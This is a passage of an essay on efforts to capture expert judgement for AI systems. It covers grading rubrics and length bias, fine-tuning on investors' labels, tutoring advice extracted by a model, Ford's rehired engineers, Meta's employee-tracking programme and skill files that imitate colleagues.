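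When the lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked the two correctly only 54.2% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality earned the same points. The lawyers may have recognised qualities, such as persuasive force, that nobody had managed to write down as criteria.

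But the better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the worse ones to make them the longer of the pair and asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. By that estimate, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time without the length effect, hardly better than the rubrics. A longer legal analysis may also be better because it covers more exceptions, and the experiment cannot separate that from a preference for length itself.

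The study shows that a professional rubric can miss differences that other professionals notice when they read the whole document. It does not show lawyers contradicting their own standards, because other lawyers had written the rubrics and no participant used both methods on the same task. The finding also matters for automatic grading, where GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the quality levels quite differently from the lawyers', with an average correlation of only 0.20.

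Splitting a judgement into separate criteria does not reliably help a model grader agree with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that separate criteria sometimes improved agreement on a complex essay question, but lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human graders from 0.54 to 0.17 when the task was to judge how well answers followed instructions.

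### Inspecting and correcting a rubric

Researchers could find these faults because the criteria were in writing. Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many points rewarded inclusion, and other researchers regrouped the criteria without changing a word. Nobody can do the same with a reward model trained on comparisons, because its standards are encoded in millions of parameters. Yang and colleagues' results favour comparisons, but they still recommend rubrics where people need to know why one answer scored higher than another.

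OpenAI has already corrected one fault. Its adjustment for HealthBench Professional, which the *KMed-31B Technical Report* also applies to the harder HealthBench conversations, is

adjusted score = score − *c* × (length − 2,000)

where length is the number of characters and *c* is 0.0000784 for the harder conversations. KMed-31B, a medical model, wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and lost about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700 and gained about 2. KMed-31B had scored higher than both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment, and scored lower than both after it.

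However, a length penalty shortens answers without fixing the underlying problem. In the experiment with the feverish baby, shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not make them any more appropriate. The penalty also deducts as many points for a useful extra paragraph as for a useless one.

Written criteria can also make graders fairer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers had no advantage when models graded with a rubric, and neither of the two models being compared favoured its own answers. This is compatible with the HealthBench results, because even if a grader does not reward length itself, a longer answer has more chances to earn points when nearly every criterion rewards including something.

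Experts can share a rubric and still apply it differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) gave experts written descriptions of each score on six aspects of a business idea, including market size and technical validity. The experts made different assumptions and set different thresholds. Scoring each aspect separately at least shows whether two experts disagree about the market or the technology, which asking them to choose between two ideas would not.

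## Models trained on one organisation's judgements, 2025–2026

A company that trains a model for its own use only has to capture the judgement of its own experts, though experts from different firms may never agree on what makes a good business idea. A hedge fund, a business school and a carmaker have produced evidence on whether records of what experts do contain knowledge missing from their explanations.

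*Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argues that AI can learn tacit knowledge only after someone has extracted it and put it into words. Its evidence comes from 102 randomised trials of job training, wage subsidies and similar programmes. Features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30% of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that practitioners' unwritten skill accounts for part of the rest. That is plausible, but the unexplained 70% also includes measurement error and other factors the trials did not record, so it cannot show how much the skill matters.

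This is too strong as a general claim about machine learning, because the rules Michalski's program learned from diagnosed soybean plants were better than those the expert had supplied. But language models follow written instructions far better than any program of the 1970s could, so experts' explanations may be more useful now.

### Sorting documents at a hedge fund

In June 2026, five researchers at Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published a test of this with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from the daily work of Bridgewater's investors. Three are about relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other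 three mostly involve separating new analysis from boilerplate, the text that recurs in every issue of a report or at the end of every email.

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. For example, they considered an article about share prices falling after Donald Trump threatened China with tariffs relevant to US markets, but not one about his claim to Greenland, even though both mix geopolitics with finance.

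The researchers first gave versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT a prompt that only stated each task. On average, the models agreed with Bridgewater's investors about 50% of the time. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and suggested changing some of the questions. A small company's first sale of shares is clearly financial news, but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better when they sorted articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant.

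These changes raised average accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The trade publication Hedge Fund Alpha reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 was the most accurate of these models, at 78.2%. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

### Sending doubtful labels to the investors

The researchers suspected that the remaining errors came from judgements that investors could not put into words, so they turned to fine-tuning. They began with labels from outside suppliers whose workers were not experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. Asking investors to relabel everything would have been expensive, so they looked for the labels most likely to need correcting:

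1. They trained a model on the non-experts' labels.
2. The model labelled the same documents again.
3. Investors reviewed only the documents on which the model disagreed with the original label.
4. The researchers used the investors' decisions to clean up the training set.

If a model cannot reproduce a label it was trained on, either the document is hard to label or the label conflicts with the others. For example, a worker might mark an article about a central banker's holiday as relevant, although the suppliers' workers marked dozens of similar articles irrelevant. The model will probably label the article irrelevant, and an investor will then see it.

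The method works much less well for mistakes that the workers make consistently. If they mark every small share sale as interesting, the model will learn to do the same, and no investor will see those articles.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers about each document and earned a reward for getting the label right. The training program scored each answer like this:

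score = reward − β × average(ln *p*_model − ln *p*_teacher)

advantage = score − average score of all the answers about that document

Here *p*_model and *p*_teacher are the probabilities that the model and a "teacher" give to each word of the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the teacher. The teacher is an earlier copy of the same model. Every 20 steps, the program replaced the teacher with the current model, but only if the current model had reached a new high in accuracy on validation documents.

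Suppose the model writes four answers, a correct label earns 1, and the penalties are too small to matter. If three answers are correct, the average score is 0.75. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. The calculation does not include the investors' reasons for choosing a label.

| Model and help given | Average accuracy |
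|---|---|
| Leading models, task simply stated | about 50% |
| Leading models, investors' instructions | mid-70s |
| Best leading model, best instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen after standard fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Qwen after the full fine-tuning method | 84.7% |

The fine-tuned model made about 15 mistakes per 100 documents, compared with about 22 for the best of the leading models. It also cost less than a thirteenth as much to run.

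### How much the labels added

Most of the improvement over the bare prompts came from knowledge the investors could put into words. Their instructions and new categories raised the leading models' accuracy by about 25 percentage points, whereas the best fine-tuned model was only 6.5 points ahead of the best model with instructions. The investors' judgement was therefore less tacit than it first seemed, although they articulated some of it only after the models had performed poorly.

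The last 6.5 points are reasonable evidence that the labels contained information the instructions did not. But the comparison is between different models, only one of which had special training. The training method also mattered a great deal. When trained on labels with the standard method, Qwen did worse than the best leading model with written instructions. A cleaner test would measure a single model's accuracy with only the investors' instructions, with only their labels, and with both.

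It is also unclear how much of the gain involved investment judgement. For the three relevance tasks, the researchers reported an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the relevant documents and rarely picks irrelevant ones. Qwen's F1 score rose from 55% to 89% with standard fine-tuning, and then only to 93% with the full method. Average accuracy on all six tasks rose by 11 points between standard fine-tuning and the full method. Much of that later gain may therefore have come from the boilerplate tasks, which require less investment judgement.

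Thinking Machines does not report how many documents the investors labelled or how often two investors agreed. The agreement rate matters because the model has little left to learn from the investors if they agree on only 85% of documents, but still performs well below an investor if they agree on 98%.

Both companies also have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines provides Tinker, the service the researchers used for training. Bridgewater says in its own version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* that it is building an "artificial investor" to match or exceed its staff in everything they do, and that beating the market depends on judgement that others lack. It also discloses that the people who prepared the research are paid partly according to the firm's revenues.

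The comparison with leading models is already out of date, because AI companies have released stronger models since June and one of them could have closed the 6.5-point gap. The researchers concluded that newer models were improving only slowly at these tasks, partly because GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate, but two neighbouring versions are weak evidence of a trend. It is therefore worth repeating the test before deciding whether to fine-tune a model.

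Bridgewater relies heavily on written knowledge in other work. *桥水的“AI改革”* ("Bridgewater's 'AI reform'"; AI原生Lab, 2026) describes Pat, an AI research assistant that several hundred of the fund's investors use every day. Pat draws on a habit of writing down reasoning that began in 1980, when the fund's founder, Ray Dalio, kept his first bond-trading rules on a legal pad. He required people to record the reasoning behind every trade so that others could criticise it, and to cross out old rules as they learned better ones. Over nearly 50 years, Bridgewater turned this reasoning into an expert system that both people and machines can read. Feigenbaum's knowledge engineers had to build up this sort of record through interviews. Even with this record, the fund needed labels to train a model to identify what was worth reading.

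### Advice drawn from tutors' replies

The fine-tuned Qwen model stores the investors' judgement in its parameters, where nobody can read it. Mina Cho and colleagues at the University of Minnesota instead used a language model to turn examples of expert work into written advice. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, they compared this advice with what experts had said in interviews.

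The examples came from 700 short exchanges that an earlier team, Wang and colleagues, had collected from online maths lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake. In one, a child said that Mike would have 10 cookies left if he had 4 and ate 3. The original tutor, a novice, praised the attempt and awarded a point. The team asked an expert for a better reply, and the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

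Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and summarised their thinking in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options, such as the strategies of asking a question, giving a hint or encouraging the child.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with the novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, it also wrote steps without access to any exchanges, and a set of at most three steps based on the exchanges.

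In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 mistakes that had not been used to write the steps. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths were split into five groups of 85 to 99, four of which received a set of steps, and each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first experiment also for how human it sounded. The table shows how much each set of steps improved GPT-4o's replies, and how far the novices' replies scored below an expert's replies to the same mistakes.

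| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap behind experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from exchanges, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps from exchanges, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o scored 0.25 points higher with the unrestricted steps from the exchanges than with the interview steps, and novices scored 0.52 points higher. Both differences are statistically reliable, though modest on a ten-point scale. The novices scored slightly above the experts (a gap of −0.09), but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they had caught up.

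### Good tutoring, or a warmer tone?

Compared with the interview steps, the steps from the exchanges mainly improved the novices' tone. They raised the novices' caring scores by 0.82 points but made no reliable difference to usefulness. GPT-4o's caring scores also improved more clearly than its usefulness scores when it used the steps.

Cho and colleagues trace this partly to the instruction to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices with those steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices whose steps GPT-4o had written without the exchanges. The interview steps mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list. The four experts would probably have recommended praise if asked to advise beginners, so the result may reflect the list format more than any limit on what experts can say.

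The scores are also a doubtful measure of expertise. The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. To check GPT-4o's scoring, eight people with tutoring experience scored a sample of 40 replies. Their ratings correlated more strongly with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so the check supports the caring result more than it supports any claim about how much children would learn.

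Much of what the experts said in interviews was apparently already available to GPT-4o, since the steps it wrote without any exchanges worked about as well as the interview steps. The researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steps from the exchanges again beat the interview steps, but were no longer reliably better than steps the models wrote without the exchanges. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interview steps worked better.

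Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of general teaching tips from university websites, one of them about positive ways to correct students. Its replies scored about as well overall as with the steps from the exchanges, but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. This is the best evidence that the exchanges contained specific knowledge about teaching maths that general advice seems to have lacked, though the steps from the exchanges did not clearly beat the interview steps on usefulness.

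A capable language model can find useful advice in experts' work, much as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chick sexing. Some of that advice was missing from one summary of interviews.

### Fitting judgement into categories

Limiting GPT-4o to three steps removed most of the benefit for novices, who trailed the experts by 0.55 points more than they did with the unrestricted steps. The three-step version had no separate step about encouragement.

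*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) is about the faint signs that experts notice before anything has measurably gone wrong, as when a design director senses that a project is losing coherence. Yuan warns that forcing these signs into rigid categories could distort the expertise a system is supposed to model, and recommends keeping partial records that experts continue to discuss and correct, and treating a model's interpretations as hypotheses. The paper sets out a vision and contains no experiment.

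The Bridgewater study gives the warning some support, because a choice between relevant and irrelevant had merged two judgements that investors make separately. But the investors dealt with this by adding a category. The missing advice about encouragement is also a simple explanation for the tutoring result. Both cases show that badly chosen categories lose information, but not that all categories distort expertise. Neither study tested anything as vague as a sense that a project is losing coherence.

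### Knowledge that left before anyone recorded it

Unlike Bridgewater and the Minnesota researchers, who could draw on records of expert judgement, Ford had lost knowledge when the people who held it left the company. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the carmaker has hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They train younger staff, run compulsory weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that had worked badly.

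Charles Poon, Ford's vice president in charge of hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected AI alone to produce a high-quality product. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had thought "ingesting the design requirements" would be enough, which suggests that managers expected the documents to contain what the engineers knew. TechSpot quotes the word as "adjusting" instead of "ingesting", which makes the remark much weaker evidence of what managers expected from the documents. Both outlets agree that experienced engineers left before Ford had captured their knowledge.

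Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, explains that the 350 included new hires and promoted staff as well as returning employees. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to a 2019 restructuring meant to flatten management and make the company more agile. The story is often reported instead as AI replacing engineers whom Ford then had to bring back.

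Ford's cars have improved since then. In J.D. Power's survey of problems during the first 90 days of ownership, the brand rose from 23rd place in 2023 to first among mass-market brands in 2026. Ford credits the veterans with much of this improvement, but it also introduced daily problem-solving meetings and longer tests, now equivalent to 15 years or 225,000 miles of driving. It still leads the industry in recalls, although managers expect them to fall as newer cars replace older ones. The reports include no figures for the AI tools before and after the engineers reprogrammed them, so Ford's experience is a useful example of what a company can lose when experts leave, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from restoring their knowledge.

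Ford still relies on AI for narrower checks. Smartphone cameras in 33 plants inspect things like hose and electrical connections and alert a worker when something looks wrong. People can usually label a photograph of a connection as good or bad, and a model can learn from those labels. But a veteran reviewing a design has to anticipate how a part might fail before it is made, and the drawings may show no sign of the problem.

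The Brookings argument fits Ford better than Bridgewater. Bridgewater's investors taught a model some of their judgement without explaining it, because their labels recorded their decisions. The engineers who left Ford had often documented neither their judgements nor their reasons, so the company had to hire experienced people. This gives such engineers some bargaining power.

Brookings also warns that people who delegate hands-on work to AI may lose the practice that builds expertise. Bridgewater wants a model to sort documents so that investors can spend more time on analysis and decisions. But its investors probably learned what matters partly by reading many documents that didn't matter. If new recruits skip that work, the fund could eventually run short of people who can correct the labels for its next model. Ford has its veterans teach younger engineers as well as reprogram its software,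 which is one way to keep developing experts.

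## Recording work as it is done, 2024–2026

An employer can try to avoid a loss like Ford's by recording experts' work while they are still there to do it.

AI companies want such records mainly to train agents, which are models that operate software and carry out long tasks by themselves. The internet contains a vast amount of finished work but little footage of anyone doing it. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Some developers have collected more finished work instead. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. Unlike a finished spreadsheet, a work trace can also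 show what the worker looked up, filled in and deleted along the way.

### From a recording to a training example

A recorder saves images of the screen and every click and keystroke. Software then divides the recording into steps, each containing the screen before an action, the action and the screen after it. It merges hundreds of mouse positions into a single action, such as a click on "Approve", and separate keystrokes into a typed phrase. The first image in each step has to come from before the person began to move the mouse. Otherwise it may show the pointer already on the correct button, which reveals the answer.

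People at work seldom announce what they are trying to do, so somebody has to add the goal afterwards. A person or a language model looks through the whole sequence and writes a short description, such as "Pay the timber invoice". In the simplest form of training, the model receives this goal, the current screen and the earlier actions. The training program then reduces the error

−ln *p*(recorded action | goal, current screen, earlier actions)

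where *p* is the probability that the model gives to what the person did next. This is behavioural cloning again, with a screen in place of a cockpit, and small errors can compound in the same way. The following screen shows whether an action worked, so developers can use it to remove steps that only produced an error message.

*OpenCUA* (2025), from a team led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, describes a public collection of about 22,600 computer tasks that people recorded for the project. The researchers found that the recorded steps alone were of limited use for training, so they had a language model write reasoning for each step. Models trained on these fuller records kept improving as the amount of data grew. But the added reasoning is a guess by a model that saw the screen, and it may not match what the person was thinking.

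In the following invented trace, an accounts clerk at a furniture maker deals with a bill:

| Time | Screen | Recorded action | What the trace omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Timber supplier's invoice for £4,800 | Opens the matching order | The clerk has caught this supplier overcharging before |
| 10:03 | Order for £4,300 | Nothing for six minutes | A phone call, in which the warehouse manager says he agreed to pay £500 for a rush delivery |
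| 10:09 | Approval form | Chooses "Approve with difference" from a menu | The clerk had been about to choose "Return to supplier" |
| 10:10 | Comment box | Types "OK per Dave" and clicks "Submit" | Who Dave is, and why his word settles the matter |

The next screen reads "Payment scheduled", so the trace looks like a success. A model trained on it might approve the next bill that is £500 too high. The call was the most important step, but the trace doesn't distinguish it from a coffee break. General Electric's machine-tool tapes had the same gap.

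More traces would help to some extent. From thousands of invoices, a model could learn that this firm usually accepts small differences from certain suppliers and sends back large ones, but not what each approval depended on. An employer could also record phone calls, or ask the clerk at the end of the day why she approved the bill. Asking her is easy for one invoice, but it is a return to interviewing experts.

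### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta began recording its US employees' computer use in April 2026. Its software, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Meta told staff that its models still struggled with basic things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. "Our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]," a spokesperson told Roytburg. The memo announcing the tool said that employees could help by doing their daily work.

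When a Meta employee asked about opting out of the recordings, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied that there was no opt-out on a company laptop. He had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The company said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews.

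Platformer compared the programme to Taylor's time studies, in which observers picked especially good workers and decided which of their movements mattered. Meta instead recorded its US staff in general and left separating good practice from bad until later.

In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees had complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. According to Meta's guidance, the tool would capture emails and direct messages that people outside the US sent to US staff, which raised questions under European privacy law. A company spokesman said the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

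One employee used Anthropic's Claude to help examine MCI's log files. She reported that MCI also had access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and when a computer went to sleep or woke up. She thought this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job", including which menu option to choose and what to do next. Other employees replicated the analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer detailed questions about them.

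Her description of the logs does not prove what Meta intended. But the company's stated purpose does not fully explain why it recorded its own employees, because a contractor can also show a model how to use a dropdown menu. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason at a staff meeting, which The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* dates to 30 April. In the leaked audio, he said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the available contractors. That argument makes sense only if the models were meant to learn some of the employees' judgement as well as their clicks.

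#### Protest, pauses and suspension

More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme by the end of May, and the number later passed 1,800. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In the petition, they also warned of leaks.

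Meta made concessions in a memo, as Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported on 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* explains that some could apply for an exemption, including people who handled sensitive material and remote workers with slow connections. The petitioners said this was not enough and demanded an end to the programme.

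Pauses in recording also change what a model can learn. People are most likely to stop a recorder when they deal with something delicate, such as a complaint about a colleague or a contract that might fall through, and these tasks often require the most judgement. A record with such gaps would contain plenty of routine work but too little of this delicate work, however many hours it covered.

Later in June, a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open data that MCI had collected. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice listed 45,000 database tables, whose contents included private conversations and "people and performance data". The collected data therefore contained much more than mouse movements. Zuckerberg had told employees that the company stripped out content "as much as is possible".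 The performance data does not show that Meta was using MCI to assess staff, since a manager's screen often contains such material.

Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Meta then suspended the programme while it investigated. A spokesperson quoted in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said there was no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

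In mid-September, Business Standard reported that MCI was still suspended but not cancelled, and that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings, or whether it had trained a model on them. MCI therefore provides good evidence of what an employer can record and how staff may react, but no evidence of how much expertise a model can learn from the recordings.

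### Colleague Skill

Office work also leaves traces that nobody set out to record, such as chat messages, emails, design documents and comments on colleagues' code. In the spring of 2026, a Chinese project called Colleague Skill was billed as a way to turn them into a stand-in for a co-worker who had left. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said he made it on a whim in under four hours. According to Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, Zhou introduced the software with a promise to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills" and an offer of "cyber-immortality". The joke spread quickly among young workers in China who were already worried about losing their jobs to AI.

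The software works, at least in the sense that it produces a usable file. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe the steps:

1. A user names the colleague and supplies material, for example chat logs from Slack or the Chinese service Feishu, emails, documents and screenshots.
2. A language model looks through the material for the colleague's working methods, including standards, procedures and rules of thumb.
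3. It separately looks for the colleague's manner, such as how they phrase objections and when they push back.
4. The software writes each set of findings as an editable document and combines the two into one file of instructions. A user can also load either part alone.
5. When the result is wrong, a user says so in ordinary language ("he would not say that"). The software revises the file and keeps the old version.

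Suppose an engineer spent years reviewing colleagues' code for an online service. The file might list what an agent should check before commenting on anything less important: who can log in, what input the program accepts and whether it reveals sensitive data. If the engineer's comments consistently show the same priorities, a language model can probably find them, much as GPT-4o found useful advice in tutors' replies.

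Colleague Skill's correction process resembles the cycle that produced MYCIN's rules, but MYCIN's engineers worked with the specialist present, while Colleague Skill is meant for use after the expert has left. The remaining staff may notice that a reply sounds wrong, but they are less likely to notice that the agent has missed a fault only their former colleague would have caught.

Zhou and his co-authors do not claim that a file faithfully reproduces anyone or improves anyone's work. They suggest testing whether it helps an agent find the same problems as the original reviewer, but have not run such a test. In late May 2026 the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, which shows interest but not usefulness. The gallery also covers public figures, and the software has a version for personal relationships, for which its developers recommend stronger rules on consent.

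### Instructions, not training

Skill files, a format from Anthropic, give a model instructions without changing its parameters. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains how an agent uses them. When the agent starts up, it loads only each skill's name and a short description, about 100 tokens in all (a token is a word or part of a word). If a task seems to match the description, the agent loads the instructions, usually under 5,000 tokens, and follows them.

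The file is therefore much more like Taylor's instruction card than Bridgewater's fine-tuned model. Anyone can read it, correct a line, move it to another model or delete it, but it can hold only what a person or a model has put into words.

Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested how much such files add. His program, Mimeo, searches for a well-known person's public writing and talks and turns them into a skill file. He compared four of these files with simpler kinds of help on 20 questions about obscure views the experts had expressed. An agent with a Mimeo file answered all 20 correctly. Without access to the sources, it got at most 10 right, even with a profile that a model had written from memory. With an ordinary keyword search of the same sources, it got 15 to 17 right.

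Kassis drew the questions from the same material as the files, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The comparison with keyword search is more useful, but 20 questions are too few to show that a distilled file is better than looking things up. Files written from memory also did some harm, leading the agent to attribute a different view to the expert on three or four questions. An agent with no file never did so.

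Researchers do not yet know whether a file can transfer judgement. Kassis gave the agent engineering tasks with hidden problems, and it found 94% to 97% of the problems whatever help it received, and even with no help. A second test, which asked the agent to apply an expert's principles to new situations, was also too easy to show whether the help made a difference. His work shows why an agent that sounds like a colleague may not make the decisions that colleague would. When four AI judges compared how much answers sounded like the expert, two preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of that person, and the other two found no difference.

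A skill file can also help only if the agent opens it, and in 16 runs in which the agent could choose whether to open one, it did so only five times. Kassis works for the company that publishes Mimeo, so he had little reason to look for such weak results. But his experts were public figures, and a model's training data may already include a good deal about them. A file based on an unknown engineer's private messages could add more, though it could also contain less that is useful.

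### Spoiling the file

Some companies ask staff to write the file themselves, which removes the need for old messages. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager in China, built a tool for these workers called an "anti-distillation skill", which is meant to spoil the file that the company receives. For example, a worker might replace "reject any payment request that waits longer than three seconds" with "follow the team's usual limits". The new wording looks professional but is useless to anyone who does not already know the limits.

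Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that Deng felt uncomfortable as soon as she saw Colleague Skill. She objected to companies turning people into files, taking away their jobs and continuing to use the files without paying those people. The article also describes an unfortunate incentive, since people become easier to replace the more clearly they reflect on their work and the more detailed their weekly reports are.

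Like Taylor's lathe workers, Deng's users are holding back what Collins called relational tacit knowledge. A manager will struggle to catch them by reading the file, because noticing a missing detail takes some of the expertise the file was supposed to supply. Running an agent on old cases would be a better check, if the company has kept cases where the detail mattered.

Workers can spoil a written account more easily than a recording, because they still have to do their jobs while being recorded. But they can settle difficult questions by phone or in the corridor, where they aren't recorded. If enough of them do, the recordings will miss the conversations in which staff explain their reasoning to each other.

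### Recording hands

Screens and messages contain little of what a baker or an electrician does, so to capture manual skill, developers mostly record people operating robots or film people's hands as they work.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot directly. In one common arrangement, the operator moves a pair of light mechanical arms and the robot's arms copy them. A computer records the camera images, the position of every joint and the commands many times a second. These are the same kinds of data as in an office trace. Because they already describe the robot's body, a model can learn to reproduce the commands without any conversion.

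In 2023, Tony Zhao and others showed with a low-cost system called ALOHA that about ten minutes of demonstrations per task were enough for a robot to slot a battery into place or open a small plastic cup with 80% to 90% success. Their model predicted short sequences of movements rather than one movement at a time, partly to limit compounding errors. Each skill was narrow, though, and a different task needed new demonstrations.

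Researchers have built larger collections to move beyond single tasks. AgiBot World, which a Chinese robot maker and its research partners released in 2025, contains more than a million recordings of 217 tasks. The AgiBot World paper reported that robots first trained on this collection performed about 30% better on average than robots first trained on an earlier collection pooled from many laboratories. The gain is useful, but recording such data requires a robot and an operator for every hour collected.

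Head-mounted cameras are much cheaper, because people can wear them while they do their normal jobs. Egocentric-10K, which the company Build AI released in 2025, contains about 10,000 hours of video from more than 2,000 factory workers. Such video contains no robot commands, so software has to estimate hand and finger positions in each frame and convert the movements into ones that a robot with different joints and proportions could make.

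The best evidence that video of people helps train robots comes from *EgoScale* (2026). Researchers from Nvidia and elsewhere trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of such video, then added a small amount of matched human and robot data. The average success rate of a robot with a many-jointed hand was 54% higher than without the video, and the model's predictions of hand movements improved steadily as the researchers added footage. Video of people can therefore replace some robot demonstrations, but the researchers still needed the robot data to connect what people do to what the robot can do.

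A camera cannot record force or touch. Two people tightening jar lids may look identical on film even if one is about to crack the glass. Somatic knowledge depends heavily on what the hands feel, which a model trained only on images has to infer from visible effects, such as dough bulging or fingers slipping slightly.

Teleoperation doesn't necessarily solve this. Many systems give the operator little or no sense of what the robot is touching, so even an expert has to work mainly by eye. The recording then shows the expert working more slowly and cautiously than they would by hand. Developers can add force sensors to the robot or pressure-sensitive gloves to the worker, but they can't add these measurements to existing video.

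People who learn from words face a similar difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and others, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of hands-on biology tasks in a laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the models, which are now more than a year old. But nearly all the novices failed despite plenty of written help, which suggests that much of what they lacked was practice.

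## The people who supply the data, 2005–2026

Meta tried to record its own staff, but AI companies buy much of their human-made training data from people they do not employ. In 2005 these people were mostly anonymous crowd workers who earned a few cents a task, and by 2026 they included lawyers and physicists hired by the hour. How a company pays and supervises them also affects the data, since someone given five minutes for a task may have no chance to use what they know.

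### From cents per task to dollars per hour

Clients on Mechanical Turk set a price for each task and could reject answers without paying for them. ImageNet's makers used almost 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), by Kotaro Hara and others, examined records of 3.8 million tasks of all kinds and found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour, though the exact figure depends on how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

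Bigger labelling projects needed a steadier workforce, which outsourcing firms and new platforms found mainly in poorer countries. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, looked at 30 companies that supply data work to the big technology firms. Twenty are headquartered in the United States, but people in the Global South do much of the work.

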